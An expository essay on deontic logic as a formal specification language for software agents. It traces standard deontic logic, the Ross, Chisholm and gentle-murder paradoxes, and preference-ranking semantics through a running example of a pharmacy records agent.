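# Deontic Logic as a Specification Language for Machine Behavior

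## What deontic logic is and why a machine's rules need it

Deontic logic is the branch of logic that studies what follows from statements of obligation, permission and prohibition. The name comes from a Greek word for "that which is binding", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic*. Medieval writers already compared duty with necessity and permission with possibility, but a lasting symbolic logic of duty appeared only in the mid-twentieth century. Since the 1980s computer scientists have used deontic logic to specify how programs, databases and software agents ought to behave, so that another program can check their behavior against the rules. It is an open question how much of a legal or ethical rule this formal version preserves, and the answer depends partly on details of the logic that look harmless at first.

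Suppose an agent manages customer records for an online pharmacy. It must delete a record when the customer asks, must not pass a record to an advertiser, and may keep the delivery address. These rules are norms, which make something obligatory, forbidden or permitted and still apply when someone breaks them. If the agent fails to delete a record, it is still obliged to delete it.

### Von Wright's logic of acts

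The modern subject began in 1951 with a paper by the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright. In the reprinted version, *Deontic Logic* (1956), permission is the only undefined notion, and it applies to kinds of act, such as theft or smoking, not to particular thefts. An act is forbidden if it is not permitted, and obligatory if not doing it is forbidden. Von Wright calls an act indifferent if both doing it and not doing it are permitted, as with smoking in a smoking compartment.

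The paper then works out how the status of a compound act depends on its parts. Doing A or B is permitted exactly when at least one of them is permitted, but there is no such rule for doing both A and B. Von Wright observes that someone may be free to promise a gift and free not to give it, yet forbidden to promise it and not give it. Similarly, the pharmacy agent might be permitted to send a courier the customer's name, and permitted to send the courier a list of medicines, but forbidden to send both, so a program that checked each act separately would wrongly allow the combination.

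Von Wright also adopts a Principle of Permission, under which, for any act, either the act or its omission is permitted. Without it, a rule book could forbid both, leaving an agent no permitted way to act. He finds no logical argument for or against a duty to do the unavoidable (to do A or not do A), and leaves the matter open.

For machines, the most useful part of the paper is its decision method. With n acts there are 2ⁿ ways to do some and omit the rest. Marking each of these combinations "permitted" or "forbidden" settles every deontic formula about those acts, and a truth table has one row for each way of marking them. Two acts give four combinations and fifteen rows, since the Principle of Permission excludes the row in which all four are forbidden. A formula that is true in every row is a law of the logic, and a program can check this without judgment. The number of rows grows quickly,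 to 255 for three acts and more than four billion for five.

### Standard deontic logic

Logicians soon applied the operators to propositions instead of acts, which let them use the well-developed logic of necessity. The result was standard deontic logic (SDL), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) describes as the most cited and studied system in the field. Broersen, Gabbay and colleagues remark in *Deontic Logic* (2013) that the field no longer regards SDL as a standard. But most later systems are attempts to repair or extend it, so it is worth knowing precisely.

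SDL takes ordinary propositional logic and adds an operator O, "it is obligatory that". If p is the proposition that the record is gone, Op means that the record ought to be gone. The other two operators are abbreviations. Pp, "it is permitted that p", stands for ¬O¬p: there is no duty to the contrary. Fp, "it is forbidden that p", stands for O¬p. (In temporal logic the letter F means "eventually"; here it means "forbidden".) Three principles govern O:

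- K: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq). If it is obligatory that q holds whenever p does, and p is obligatory, then q is obligatory. An agent that ought to export a file, and ought to log the file if it exports it, ought to log it.
- D: Op → ¬O¬p. Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden. Equivalently, whatever is obligatory is permitted.
- Necessitation: if p is a theorem, then Op is a theorem too. It is obligatory, for instance, that the record is either gone or not gone.

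Von Wright declined to adopt the rule of necessitation, and few people defend it on its merits. Logicians keep it mainly because it places SDL in a large, well-studied family of logics, and on one common reading it implies little more than that some things are impermissible.

The formulas get their meaning from possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. Relative to each world, at least one world must be acceptable, or ideal, meaning that everything obligatory in the first world holds in the second. Op is true at a world if p holds in all the worlds acceptable relative to it, Pp if p holds in at least one of them, and Fp if p holds in none.

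Suppose a customer has asked an agent to delete a record, but the agent has kept it. Call this situation w, and suppose that only two worlds are acceptable from it. The record is gone in both, and the agent sends the customer a confirmation in only one. At w, deletion is therefore obligatory, keeping the record is forbidden, and sending a confirmation is permitted but not obligatory. The model allows the record to exist at w because the worlds acceptable from w need not include w itself.

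The same picture explains the three principles. K holds because if p → q and p are both true in every acceptable world, so is q. Necessitation holds because a theorem is true in every world, including the acceptable ones. D holds as long as there is at least one acceptable world, because p and ¬p cannot both be true in it. Deontic logic deliberately omits Op → p, the counterpart of the familiar principle that whatever is necessary is true, because it would mean that nobody ever breaks a rule.

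SDL's definitions imply that every proposition is obligatory, forbidden or optional, but real rule books have gaps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of storing someone's search data on a website before any law has dealt with the practice. The law has neither allowed nor forbidden it, and SDL has no formula for that condition. A program that concludes it has permission because it finds no prohibition is mistaking a gap in the law for consent. The distinction between weak and strong permission is meant to separate the absence of a prohibition from actual consent.

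### Why a norm is not a constraint

Programmers used constraints to state what must hold of a system long before they took up deontic logic. Meyer, Wieringa and Dignum, in *The Role of Deontic Logic in the Specification of Information Systems*, separate hard constraints from soft ones. A hard constraint describes something that cannot be otherwise in the part of the world the system keeps data about. For example, a person's age never decreases, so a personnel database that shows an employee growing younger is wrong. A soft constraint describes something desirable that people can fail to do, such as returning a library book within three weeks. A database that shows a book as overdue may be correct, and one that could not record overdue books would be of little use to the library.

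If the rule is written as a plain axiom, p ("the record is gone"), then logging the fact ¬p puts a contradiction in the theory. Classical logic derives every formula from a contradiction, including permission to do anything at all. Writing the rule as Op ("it is obligatory that p") avoids this because Op is consistent with ¬p, so the program can report the breach and still act on the duty.

Meyer and colleagues apply this in their library example. A borrower who takes out a book has a duty to return it within three weeks. If the borrower fails to do so, a special atom V, for "violation", becomes true, with a label for the particular borrower and book. A further rule, V → O(pay), then obliges the borrower to pay a fine of two dollars. Meyer and colleagues base their case for deontic logic on the need for such follow-up rules. A designer who accepts that things will go wrong has to specify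 what should happen next, which requires a specification that can identify the failure as a violation.

A sceptic can answer that none of this needs a special logic, because a designer can list the states that must never occur and have the program refuse every step that leads to one. This argument has considerable merit, since preventing violations is better than detecting them where the designer controls every step. In *Introduction*, McNamara and Prakken grant that in many applications it is best to physically enforce rules about access to files. They also note that researchers in AI and law had made little use of deontic logic, perhaps because so many legal concepts, such as "vehicle" and "nationality", are definitions rather than duties.

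The sceptic can draw on logicians' own work to argue that, if a prohibition only identifies a set of bad states, one might as well use that set directly, without deontic logic. In the 1950s, Alan Ross Anderson and Stig Kanger independently showed how to define obligation using necessity and a single constant. Let s mean "someone has broken a norm". Then Op is short for □(¬p → s), which means that, necessarily, if p fails, someone has broken a norm. If we also assume that breaking a norm is avoidable, every theorem of SDL follows. Meyer and colleagues treat actions similarly, so that an action is forbidden if performing it always leads to a state in which V, the marker for a violation, holds.

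The reduction helps the sceptic less than it seems to, because in these systems the violation states stay in the model, where a program can enter them, recognise them and work out what to do next. A list of forbidden states helps keep the program out of those states but gives no guidance once it is in one. Suppose a courier's mistake exposes one of the pharmacy's records. Every state the agent can now reach contains the leak and is therefore on the list, so the list does not distinguish between warning the customer and doing nothing. A defender of the list can add marks for different breaches and rules for what to do under each mark, but those additions make the list a deontic logic in another notation.

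So the list is enough, and simpler, where no breach can happen or where nothing depends on one. Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot proposed a similar test. As McNamara and Prakken report it, deontic logic deserves to be taken seriously whenever a system must make explicit, and reason about, the difference between what ought to be the case and what is. A rule's wording is a poor guide to whether it passes this test. *Deontic logic in the representation of law* (1992) attributes much of the disagreement about the logic's usefulness to a preoccupation with the surface formulation of statutes. On a well-run computer, "No user may read another user's files" can be an ordinary constraint even though it sounds like a norm. "The agent deletes records on request" sounds like a description, but it becomes a norm as soon as somebody needs to know what happens when the agent doesn't delete them.

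### Ross's paradox and free choice permission

SDL can describe a breach, but it also has some odd consequences. Alf Ross published two of the oldest puzzles in 1941. For Ross's paradox, let m be "the agent posts the letter" and b "the agent burns the letter", and suppose that Om.

1. m → (m ∨ b) is a theorem of propositional logic.
2. Necessitation gives O(m → (m ∨ b)).
3. K turns this into Om → O(m ∨ b).
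4. Since Om, it follows that O(m ∨ b).

A duty to post the letter therefore implies a duty to post it or burn it, and burning it fulfils this second duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with an offender who claims to have done at least one thing right by burning the letter.

The inference from "post" to "post or burn" also applies to the pharmacy agent. If it ought to delete a record, it also ought to delete it or publish it. The harm depends on what the program does with derived duties. If it holds the agent to the whole list of norms, the derived duty changes nothing, because publishing the record without deleting it still violates the original duty. But a planner that considers a derived duty on its own and looks for the easiest way to fulfil it may well publish the record. A second agent that receives only the message "delete or publish" from the first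 may well do the same.

Some philosophers think this is just an elementary confusion, or a point about conversation, since nobody who knows that John ought to post the letter would tell him merely to post it or burn it. Others reject the general principle behind it, that whatever follows logically from something obligatory is also obligatory. But that principle also lets a program infer "the agent ought to delete the record" from "the agent ought to delete the record and tell the customer", so a logic without it needs some substitute.

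SDL proves too little about free choice permission. When a host tells a guest, "You may sleep on the sofa-bed or on the guest-room bed", the guest concludes that each bed is allowed. SDLans translate this as P(s ∨ g), which is true as long as at least one of the two is permitted, so neither Ps nor Pg follows. Von Wright had noticed the ambiguity and chose the weaker meaning in a footnote. An agent using SDL, told "you may send the prescription to the clinic or to the courier", could not conclude that it may send it to the clinic, nor that it may send it to the courier.

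The 2010 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* shows why we can't fix this by adding the missing inference, P(p ∨ q) → (Pp ∧ Pq), as an axiom. SDL already proves Pp → P(p ∨ q) for any q, since a ban on the whole disjunction would include a ban on p. Together, the two formulas imply Pp → Pq, so if anything is permitted, everything is. A machine with permission to read its own clock could infer permission to publish the pharmacy's database. Nothing would be obligatory either, but necessitation makes logical truths obligatory, so the enlarged system contradicts itself.

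Even without the new axiom, SDL derives permission to "send the prescription to the clinic or publish it" from permission to send it to the clinic. Any person or language model that reads the derived permission as ordinary English will take it to mean that either action is allowed.

Meyer and colleagues consider both puzzles harmless. If O is read as "ideally", Ross's inference is no longer strange, because in any ideal world where the agent posts the letter, it is also true that the agent posts it or burns it. The logical "or" still differs from the English one, so translation requires care. The only puzzles they take seriously concern duties that arise when someone has broken another duty, above all Chisholm's paradox. This view seems right for a program that merely compares facts with formulas, but it understates the danger for an agent that acts on the formulas it derives, or on sentences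 that somebody has made out of them.

### What a program can check, and with what evidence

A program can check four different things against a set of norms, and approving one does not approve the others. The smallest is a single action, such as sending a particular file to a particular address. To decide whether the agent may do this now, the program needs the norms and the current state, and it can decide before the file is sent.

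Some breaches don't appear at that level. An agent that ignores every deletion request may never perform a forbidden action, but it breaks its duty by letting time pass without deleting anything. The breach appears only in a run, or trace, which is the sequence of states or events that a system passes through. A month's log is a run, and a program can search it for a request with no deletion after it. It can also find that the courier received the customer's name on Monday and the list of medicines on Tuesday. Under Meyer and colleagues' definition, whether an action is forbidden depends on the state in which it ends. An agent that copies patient files to a public server, processes them there and then wipes the server may end in a permitted state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes "goal norms", which apply to the end state, from "process norms", which cover every state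 along the way, and only a process norm would catch this agent.

A plan is a course of action that the agent has not yet carried out. Checking a plan can prevent violations that checking a run would only detect afterward, but the result is no more reliable than the forecast of how the world will respond. A policy, which is a rule that fixes what the agent does in every situation it may meet, is the hardest to check. Approving a policy means approving every run it could produce, including runs nobody has seen, so the program needs a model of the agent's surroundings as well as of the agent.

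The checker is a small trusted program that decides whether a run, plan, policy or proof satisfies a formal specification. (A single action counts as a run of one step.) It should be small so that people can inspect it and rely on it when they cannot rely on the agent. The agent, or a large program that nobody has inspected, can do some of the work by supplying a certificate, which is evidence that comes with an output and lets the checker confirm a property without redoing the search.

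Ross's four-line derivation is a small certificate that O(m ∨ b) follows from Om. A program might fill in a large table or search through possible proofs to find this out, but a checker given the four lines only has to confirm that each is an axiom, a premise or the result of applying a rule. A negative answer can also have a certificate. The situation w and its two acceptable worlds show that Op does not guarantee p, and a checker only has to examine those three worlds. Neither kind of certificate establishes the facts that go into the formulas. A checker can confirm that the agent was permitted to send a record if the customer had consented, but it has to rely on a log, a sensor or a person to determine whether the customer had consented.

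## Chisholm's paradox and duties that arise after a breach

The duty to pay the library's fine for an overdue book is a contrary-to-duty obligation, meaning one that applies when someone has violated another obligation. Other examples are a duty to apologise for a broken promise and a company's duty to warn customers after it leaks their data. In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published *Contrary-to-duty imperatives and deontic logic*, whose central example SDL can't adequately represent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this example and similar ones with making deontic logic a distinct branch of logic rather than just an application of the logic of necessity.

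### Jones and his neighbours

Chisholm's example has four sentences:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If Jones does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. Jones does not go.

This is an ordinary situation. Jones is letting his neighbours down, and making them wait for him would be worse. The sentences seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others, so a faithful translation should preserve both features.

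Let g be "Jones goes" and t "Jones tells them he is coming". The most literal translation keeps "ought" where the English has it, before the "if" in sentence 2 and after it in sentence 3. That gives Og, O(g → t), ¬g → O¬t and ¬g. SDL then derives a contradiction:

1. O(g → t) → (Og → Ot) is an instance of axiom K.
2. O(g → t) is a premise, so Og → Ot follows by modus ponens (from "if A then B" and A, infer B).
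3. Og is a premise, so Ot follows by modus ponens.
4. ¬g → O¬t and ¬g are premises, so O¬t follows by modus ponens.
5. Ot → ¬O¬t is an instance of axiom D.
6. Lines 3 and 5 give ¬O¬t, which contradicts line 4.

The contradiction needs all four premises. The three rules are consistent on their own, but adding ¬g, the fact that Jones stays at home, produces a contradiction, so the rules imply g. This means that in SDL, three statements about what Jones ought to do imply that he goes. The translation has turned a norm back into a hard constraint, and a developer who tests it only on runs where everyone follows the rules won't see the problem.

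### Four translations and what each one tells an agent

"Ought" can govern a whole conditional or only its second half, so sentences 2 and 3 have two SDL translations each. The table shows the four combinations, with Og and ¬g held fixed.

| Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Consistent? | Independence | Derived duty about telling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O(g → t) | ¬g → O¬t | No | Lost only through the contradiction | Both to tell and not to tell |
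| O(g → t) | O(¬g → ¬t) | Yes | Lost: sentence 3 follows from sentence 1 | To tell |
| g → Ot | ¬g → O¬t | Yes | Lost: sentence 2 follows from sentence 4 | Not to tell |
| g → Ot | O(¬g → ¬t) | Yes | Lost for both conditionals | None |

Independence fails because the material conditional (→) is true whenever its first half is false. So g → (¬g → ¬t) is a theorem, and necessitation and K turn it into Og → O(¬g → ¬t). The same steps also prove Og → O(¬g → t). When "ought" governs the whole conditional, Jones's duty to go therefore implies both "if he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them" and "if he doesn't go, he ought to tell them". Likewise, ¬g implies both g → Ot and g → O¬t, so in each case the translation loses the difference between a rule and its opposite.

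Suppose the pharmacy agent ought to keep a record confidential. If the record stays confidential, the agent ought not to send the customer a breach notice, because false alarms frighten people. If the record does not stay confidential, it ought to send the notice. Then the record leaks. These rules have exactly the form of Chisholm's, with "the record stays confidential" for g and "the agent sends no breach notice" for t.

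In the second row of the table, the agent has a duty not to warn the customer. In the fourth row it has no duty either way, so an agent that acts only on derived duties does nothing. The third row yields the right duty, to send the notice, but has a separate defect, discussed below. The outcome in the first row depends on how the program handles contradictions. If it halts when it finds one, the agent stops getting guidance just after the leak. Three of the four translations therefore break down once the agent has failed in a duty. McNamara and Prakken report that Khosla and Maibaum wanted deontic logic for this very situation, to specify the corrective actions that a computer in a fault-tolerant system must take when it fails to perform as it should.

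A program that doesn't detect the contradiction is more dangerous. *Bridging between LegalRuleML and TPTP for Automated Normative Reasoning* (Steen and Fuenmayor, 2022) connects a standard format for exchanging legal rules to automated theorem provers, which search for proofs that a conclusion follows from given assumptions. The paper uses Chisholm's sentences as its running example. A prover given the literal translation can derive every formula, including an obligation to kill the neighbours.

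A checker would accept that proof as a certificate because every step is valid. To reject it, the checker would also have to require evidence that the premises are consistent, such as a small model in which all of them are true. Writing the rules in LegalRuleML does not prevent this problem, because the format deliberately leaves open which logic gives its rules their meaning. Whoever connects it to a prover has to choose a translation, possibly without realising it.

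Van der Torre, Parent and Sun give another translation in *Dyadic Standard Deontic Logic*. They add a necessity operator □ and write the conditionals as □(g → Ot) and □(¬g → O¬t). Both conditionals must hold in every possible situation, so the fact that Jones stays at home no longer implies either of them, and the four formulas are consistent and independent. But they don't express that, ideally, Jones goes and tells. If we add that ideal as O(g ∧ t), the contradiction returns, because O(g ∧ t) implies Ot while sentences 3 and 4 still imply O¬t.

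### Two kinds of detachment

Chisholm's contradiction comes from two ways of deriving an unconditional duty from a conditional one. Deontic detachment applies when the condition is obligatory. Jones ought to go, and he ought to tell if he goes, so he ought to tell. Factual detachment applies when the condition is true. Jones isn't going, and he ought not to tell if he isn't, so he ought not to tell. Each inference sounds right by itself, but a logic that allows both without restriction gives Jones opposite duties.

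Almost everyone in the field now accepts that SDL's operator combined with a material conditional cannot express sentence 3, but they disagree about what to use instead. In *Dyadic Deontic Detachment*, Loewer and Belzer note that many took the paradox to show that deontic logic needs a two-place operator, O(B/A), for "B ought to be the case given A". Others keep the one-place operator and replace the material conditional with a stronger one. They usually give up deontic detachment, arguing that sentence 2 describes only what Jones should do if all goes well and does not guide him if he is staying at home.

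### Quick repairs

Before building a new logic, it is reasonable to see whether a small change to SDL would do. Axiom D is the obvious candidate, since D is what makes opposite duties contradictory, and some philosophers would drop it anyway because they believe in real moral dilemmas. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains why this doesn't help. Without D the literal translation is consistent, but it still implies Ot and O¬t, although nothing in the story suggests that Jones faces a dilemma. The conflict then spreads to matters that have nothing to do with Jones. Let r be any proposition at all:

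1. t → (¬t → r) is a theorem of propositional logic.
2. Necessitation gives O(t → (¬t → r)).
3. K, applied twice, gives Ot → (O¬t → Or).
4. Since Ot and O¬t, it follows that Or.

This is deontic explosion, in which one conflict of duties makes everything obligatory. Everything is also forbidden, since r could be the negation of any proposition, so nothing is permitted. In terms of possible worlds, dropping D allows a situation from which no world is acceptable. The set of acceptable worlds is then empty, and every proposition is trivially true in all members of an empty set. The program can no longer prove absurd facts, as it could from the original contradiction, but it can still prove absurd duties, which an agent would act on. McNamara and Prakken remark that, as far as they know, nobody has proposed solving these paradoxes by allowing obligations to conflict.

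A programmer might prefer to cancel a duty once someone has broken it. Deleting Og when Jones isn't going removes the contradiction. Some proposals based on defeasible rules, which hold unless something blocks them, have a similar effect. In *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations*, Prakken and Sergot argue against this approach using the regulations for a holiday cottage. There must be no fence. If there is a fence, it must be white. If the cottage is by the sea, there may be a fence. An owner by the sea who puts up a fence violates nothing, because the ban has an exception for that case. An inland owner with a white fence obeys the colour rule but still violates the ban and has to pay any fine. A program that cancels broken duties would treat the two owners alike and lose the record of the inland owner's violation, even though the norms were put in the specification to record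 violations.

Another repair uses one operator, O₁, for primary duties and another, O₂, for duties that arise after a breach. Jones then has O₁t and O₂¬t, which do not contradict each other. Van der Torre and colleagues point out that a duty may be primary in one context and secondary in another, and that one breach can follow another. If Jones stays at home but tells the neighbours he is coming, he should apologise afterwards. If he doesn't apologise, some further duty may apply. Each step seems to need a new operator, so a rule book with five levels of penalty would need at least five.

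The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that we have no independent reason to think Chisholm's sentences are inconsistent or that one of them is redundant. Resolving the paradox by accepting either claim also wouldn't help the designer of the pharmacy agent, who would still have to specify what the agent should do after a leak.

### The pragmatic oddity

The third row of the table seemed right because it implies that Jones ought not to announce a visit he won't make. But it has a subtler defect, called the pragmatic oddity. Repplinger's *Contrary-to-duty Obligations* illustrates it with a short example from the paper that named it. You ought to keep your promise (Ok). If you haven't kept it, you ought to apologise (¬k → Oa). You haven't kept it (¬k). Oa follows, and SDL lets us combine any two obligations into one, which gives O(k ∧ a), meaning that you ought to keep your promise and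 apologise for not keeping it.

This is logically consistent, since people sometimes apologise for things they haven't done. But nobody who accepts the three premises thinks that the best outcome is a kept promise followed by an apology for breaking it. The conclusion is hard to avoid in SDL because both duties have to describe the same set of acceptable worlds. The promise is kept in those worlds, and breaking it in the actual world adds an apology to them.

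More elaborate systems can have the same problem. Kjos-Hanssen (2016) recounts in *Models of the Chisholm set* that it arose as an objection to a logic by Andrew Jones and Ingmar Pörn, which already distinguished ideal from sub-ideal alternatives to the actual world. In every ideal alternative, the Jones in the example goes to help and has a duty to say that he is coming, but does not say it.

Kjos-Hanssen also discusses a version in which you ought not to have a dog, but if you do, you ought to put up a warning sign. A person will see that the sign is needed only if the dog stays. A planner that treats its current duties as a joint description of the goal will get rid of the dog and still put up the sign. For the pharmacy agent, the corresponding goal after a leak is a confidential record and a notice that it leaked. An agent that can't undo the leak may do no harm with this goal, since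 it can only send the notice. The danger is greater when the agent can still meet the original duty, because it may then carry out both duties.

### Gentle murder

In 1984 James Forrester published a paradox that several of the solutions to Chisholm's do not resolve. Smith has a duty not to kill his mother, but if he kills her anyway, he ought to kill her gently. He does kill her. If m stands for "Smith kills his mother" and s for "Smith kills her gently", the premises are O¬m, m → Os and m. We also need s → m, which we treat as a logical truth because killing someone gently is killing them.

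1. m → Os and m give Os by modus ponens.
2. Necessitation turns s → m into O(s → m).
3. K turns this into Os → Om, so Om follows.
4. D gives Om → ¬O¬m, which contradicts the premise O¬m.

The logic implies that Smith ought to kill his mother even before the last step. Software policies often contain rules with the same structure, such as "Do not send records to advertisers; if you send one, send it encrypted." A program that has sent one record can derive from this rule a duty to send records to advertisers.

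The example is awkward for several popular approaches. Some logics separate the time of the breach from the time of the later duty, but here the killing and the gentleness happen together. Others treat the condition as a state of affairs and the duty as an act, but here both are acts, and in the cottage fence example both are states. It is also hard to call one duty merely ideal and the other actual, as one can with Jones, because Smith's duty not to kill is fully actual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a further difficulty for unrestricted factual detachment. If Smith is going to kill his mother tomorrow, although he could easily refrain, that fact alone obliges him today to kill her gently. An agent could therefore acquire a duty to do something bad carefully just by being about to do it.

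The derivation would be blocked at step 3 if we rejected the principle that whatever follows from something obligatory is also obligatory. Rejecting it also blocks Ross's paradox. Prakken and Sergot would keep the principle, at least in some restricted form, because someone told not to kill must surely be able to infer that he ought not to kill by strangling.

A better reply is that the paradox rests on a confusion of scope, a mistake about how much of the sentence "ought" governs. On this view, inspired by the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda, "he ought to kill her gently" presupposes the killing and means only that it ought to be gentle. "Ought" governs "gently" but not "kill", so no duty to kill follows.

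This is good advice for anyone translating the advertiser rule. If e means "the connection is encrypted", the duty after a breach becomes Oe, and e does not imply that the agent sends anything. The contradiction disappears, but SDL still combines the duties into a single duty to have an encrypted connection and send nothing over it, which is a mild case of the pragmatic oddity. The reply does not help with Chisholm's paradox, because "do not tell them" does not contain "do not go", so there is nothing to move out of the operator's scope.

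Prakken and Sergot think the more basic problem is that SDL divides worlds only into ideal and non-ideal. "If you kill, kill gently" means that some non-ideal worlds are better than others. SDL cannot express that, which is why logics that rank worlds are the usual next step.

### What a solution has to achieve

José Carmo and Andrew Jones drew up a list of requirements for any solution. It had seven items in the 1990s and nine by 2002. In the later version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, the requirements are as follows:

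1. The translated sentences are consistent.
2. They are logically independent, so none follows from the rest.
3. The solution also works for examples in which time and action play no part, such as the cottage fence.
4. The two conditional obligations have analogous logical forms.
5. We can derive actual obligations, such as Jones's duty not to say he is coming, now that he has decided not to go.
6. We can derive ideal obligations, such as the duty to go and tell.
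7. We can express that someone has violated an obligation.
8. The pragmatic oddity does not follow.
9. The form of each sentence does not depend on the forms of the others.

The last item matters a great deal for a rule book that people amend. Suppose the pharmacy has a rule that if the agent shares a record with a courier, it must log the transfer. This is an ordinary conditional duty, but if somebody later adds a rule against sharing records with couriers, the same sentence states a contrary-to-duty obligation. If such obligations needed a special form, every new prohibition could force the pharmacy to retranslate old rules that had not changed. Kjos-Hanssen reports a similar argument from Carmo and Jones that all conditional duties should have one form, because otherwise the form of a sentence would depend on what happens to be a duty.

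Actual obligations are hard to derive because they depend on which actions are still possible. In a longer version of the dog example, an owner who has a dog and no sign ought to put up a fence. Whether the owner's actual duty is to remove the dog, put up the sign or build the fence depends on what the owner can still do, so a program needs that information as well as the rules.

SDL's best translation, in the third row of the table, meets more of the listed requirements than its reputation suggests. It is consistent, gives both conditionals the same form, yields the actual duty not to tell, and expresses the violation as Og ∧ ¬g. But its formulas are not logically independent, it cannot derive the ideal duty to tell, and it produces the pragmatic oddity. Adding □ restores independence but does not fix the other two problems.

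The list is not entirely neutral, since Carmo and Jones designed their own logic to satisfy it. A defender of purely temporal solutions could question the third requirement, and a defender of the literal translation could point out that Chisholm's English puts "ought" in different places in the two conditionals. The list is also incomplete for machines. It doesn't require that a program be able to decide, in a reasonable time, which obligations follow from a set of rules and facts, so a logic could meet all nine requirements and still be of no use to a checker.

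## Conditional obligations defined by ranking outcomes

In the late 1960s the philosophers Sven Danielsson and Bengt Hansson replaced SDL's two classes of world with a ranking of worlds from better to worse. David Lewis explains the idea in a 1974 essay, reprinted in *Papers in ethics and social philosophy* (Lewis, 2000). You ought not to be robbed, so you also ought not to be robbed and then helped. But given that you have been robbed, you ought to be helped. The robbery has ruled out the best worlds, and in the best of those that remain, someone helps you.

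### What "best" means

A model consists of a set of worlds, a relation that orders them by how good they are, and a record of what is true in each. An A-world is a world in which A is true. The definition of conditional obligation is then short:

O(B/A) is true exactly when B is true in all the best A-worlds.

The unconditional duty OB is short for O(B/⊤), where ⊤ is any tautology, so it means that B is true in the best worlds overall. P(B/A), "B is permitted given A", means that B is true in at least one of the best A-worlds.

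"Best" can be defined in two ways, and the choice matters to a programmer. Parent (2021), in *Preference Semantics for Hansson-type Dyadic Deontic Logic*, calls a world optimal if it is at least as good as every alternative, and maximal if no alternative is strictly better. Logicians have used both definitions, often without clearly separating them. The definitions agree if the ranking compares every pair of worlds, but real policies leave some pairs unranked. Suppose the pharmacy agent can report a leak by phone or by letter, and nobody has ranked one above the other. Both worlds are maximal, but neither is optimal. A program that looks for optimal worlds finds none, so everything becomes obligatory after a leak, as in SDL without axiom D.

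Lewis discusses another case with no best worlds, in which worlds keep getting better without end. If a sooner reply is always better and the delay can be any length above zero, there is no best reply. Lewis's truth condition handles such cases by comparing worlds directly instead of looking for a best one. It implies that the agent ought to reply within a second, within half a second, within a quarter of a second, and so on. The agent can fulfil each of these duties but not all of them together. This problem cannot arise with a finite set of worlds.

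### Jones's four worlds

Chisholm's story needs only four worlds, since Jones either goes or stays and either tells his neighbours or doesn't. Van der Torre and colleagues rank them as follows, with g for going and t for telling:

| Rank | World | What is true there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | Help and tell | g, t |
| 2 | Help only | g, ¬t |
| 3 | Neither | ¬g, ¬t |
| 4 (worst) | Tell only | ¬g, t |

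The translation is Og, O(t/g), O(¬t/¬g) and ¬g. Jones goes in the best world overall, so Og is true. The best world in which he goes is "help and tell", so O(t/g) is true. The best world in which he doesn't go is "neither", so O(¬t/¬g) is true. The ranking is the same at every world, so these three formulas are true at every world. The fourth, ¬g, is true at "neither", so all four sentences are true together there and are therefore consistent.

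To show that none follows from the others, we need four situations in each of which exactly one sentence is false. Changing the ranking, or the world that is actual, produces them:

| Ranking, best first | Actual world | The only false sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Neither, help and tell, help only, tell only | Neither | Og |
| Help only, help and tell, neither, tell only | Neither | O(t/g) |
| Help and tell, help only, tell only, neither | Neither | O(¬t/¬g) |
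| Help and tell, help only, neither, tell only | Help and tell | ¬g |

The four sentences do not determine the whole ranking. They require "help and tell" to be strictly best and "neither" to be better than "tell only", but "help only" could come anywhere below the top. Its position matters if Jones's phone is dead, because O(g/¬t), the duty to go even without telling, depends on whether "help only" is better than "neither". Anyone who enters a complete ranking into a program has to choose between the two, perhaps without noticing that the choice is not determined by the four sentences.

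A ranking also handles longer chains of violations. To express that Jones ought to apologise if he stays at home after telling his neighbours he is coming, we split the "tell only" world into a better one with an apology and a worse one without. Five levels of penalty require more worlds but no new operators. Gentle murder requires three grades, which from best to worst are no killing, gentle killing and violent killing. Smith's duty not to kill and his duty to kill gently if he kills are then both true, and no unconditional duty to kill follows.

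The definition implies that O(A/A) is true for every A, since the best A-worlds are all A-worlds. For example, it implies that, given that Smith kills his mother, he ought to kill her. This is trivial as a statement about rankings, but a planner should not treat such an obligation as a goal.

Hansson's logic is decidable, meaning that a program can always determine whether a formula is valid, so it also meets the practical requirement missing from Carmo and Jones's list. Spohn (1975) proved this in *An Analysis of Hansson's Dyadic Deontic Logic*, where he also gave axioms for the logic and proved that they yield every valid formula. *Normative Conditional Reasoning as a Fragment of HOL* (2023) reports a computer implementation of a related family of systems.

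### What Jones must do now

A drawback of this solution is that Jones's only unconditional duty about telling is to say that he is coming, even though he is staying home. Both ¬g and O(¬t/¬g) are true at his world, so factual detachment would give O¬t, the duty not to tell. But O¬t means that he doesn't tell in the best worlds overall, and in those worlds he goes and tells. So O¬t is false and factual detachment fails. Deontic detachment succeeds because, if the best worlds overall are all g-worlds, they are also the best g-worlds. Og and O(t/g) therefore imply Ot, the duty to tell.

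The pharmacy agent is in the same position after a leak. It has a duty to send a breach notice given the leak, and an unconditional duty not to send one, so a program that acts only on unconditional duties will not send the notice.

Querying the conditional duties, with the known facts as the condition, solves this problem only if someone chooses the facts carefully. If they include the forecast that the agent will send no notice, O(A/A) implies that it ought to send none. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related objection from the philosopher Judith Decew. Someone who is going to break a promise still ought to keep it while they can, and has nothing to apologise for yet. On this view, a conditional duty becomes unconditional only when its condition is settled, that is, when nobody can change it any more.

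Hansson-style logics can express this. In the system that van der Torre and colleagues describe, O(B/A) and □A together imply OB, where □A means that A is true in every world of the model. To apply this rule to Jones, we have to delete the two worlds in which he goes. The duty not to tell then follows, as it should. But this logic also makes whatever is true in every world obligatory, so Jones now ought to stay at home, and his duty to go no longer holds. We can therefore use the model to guide him or to record his violation, but not both at once.

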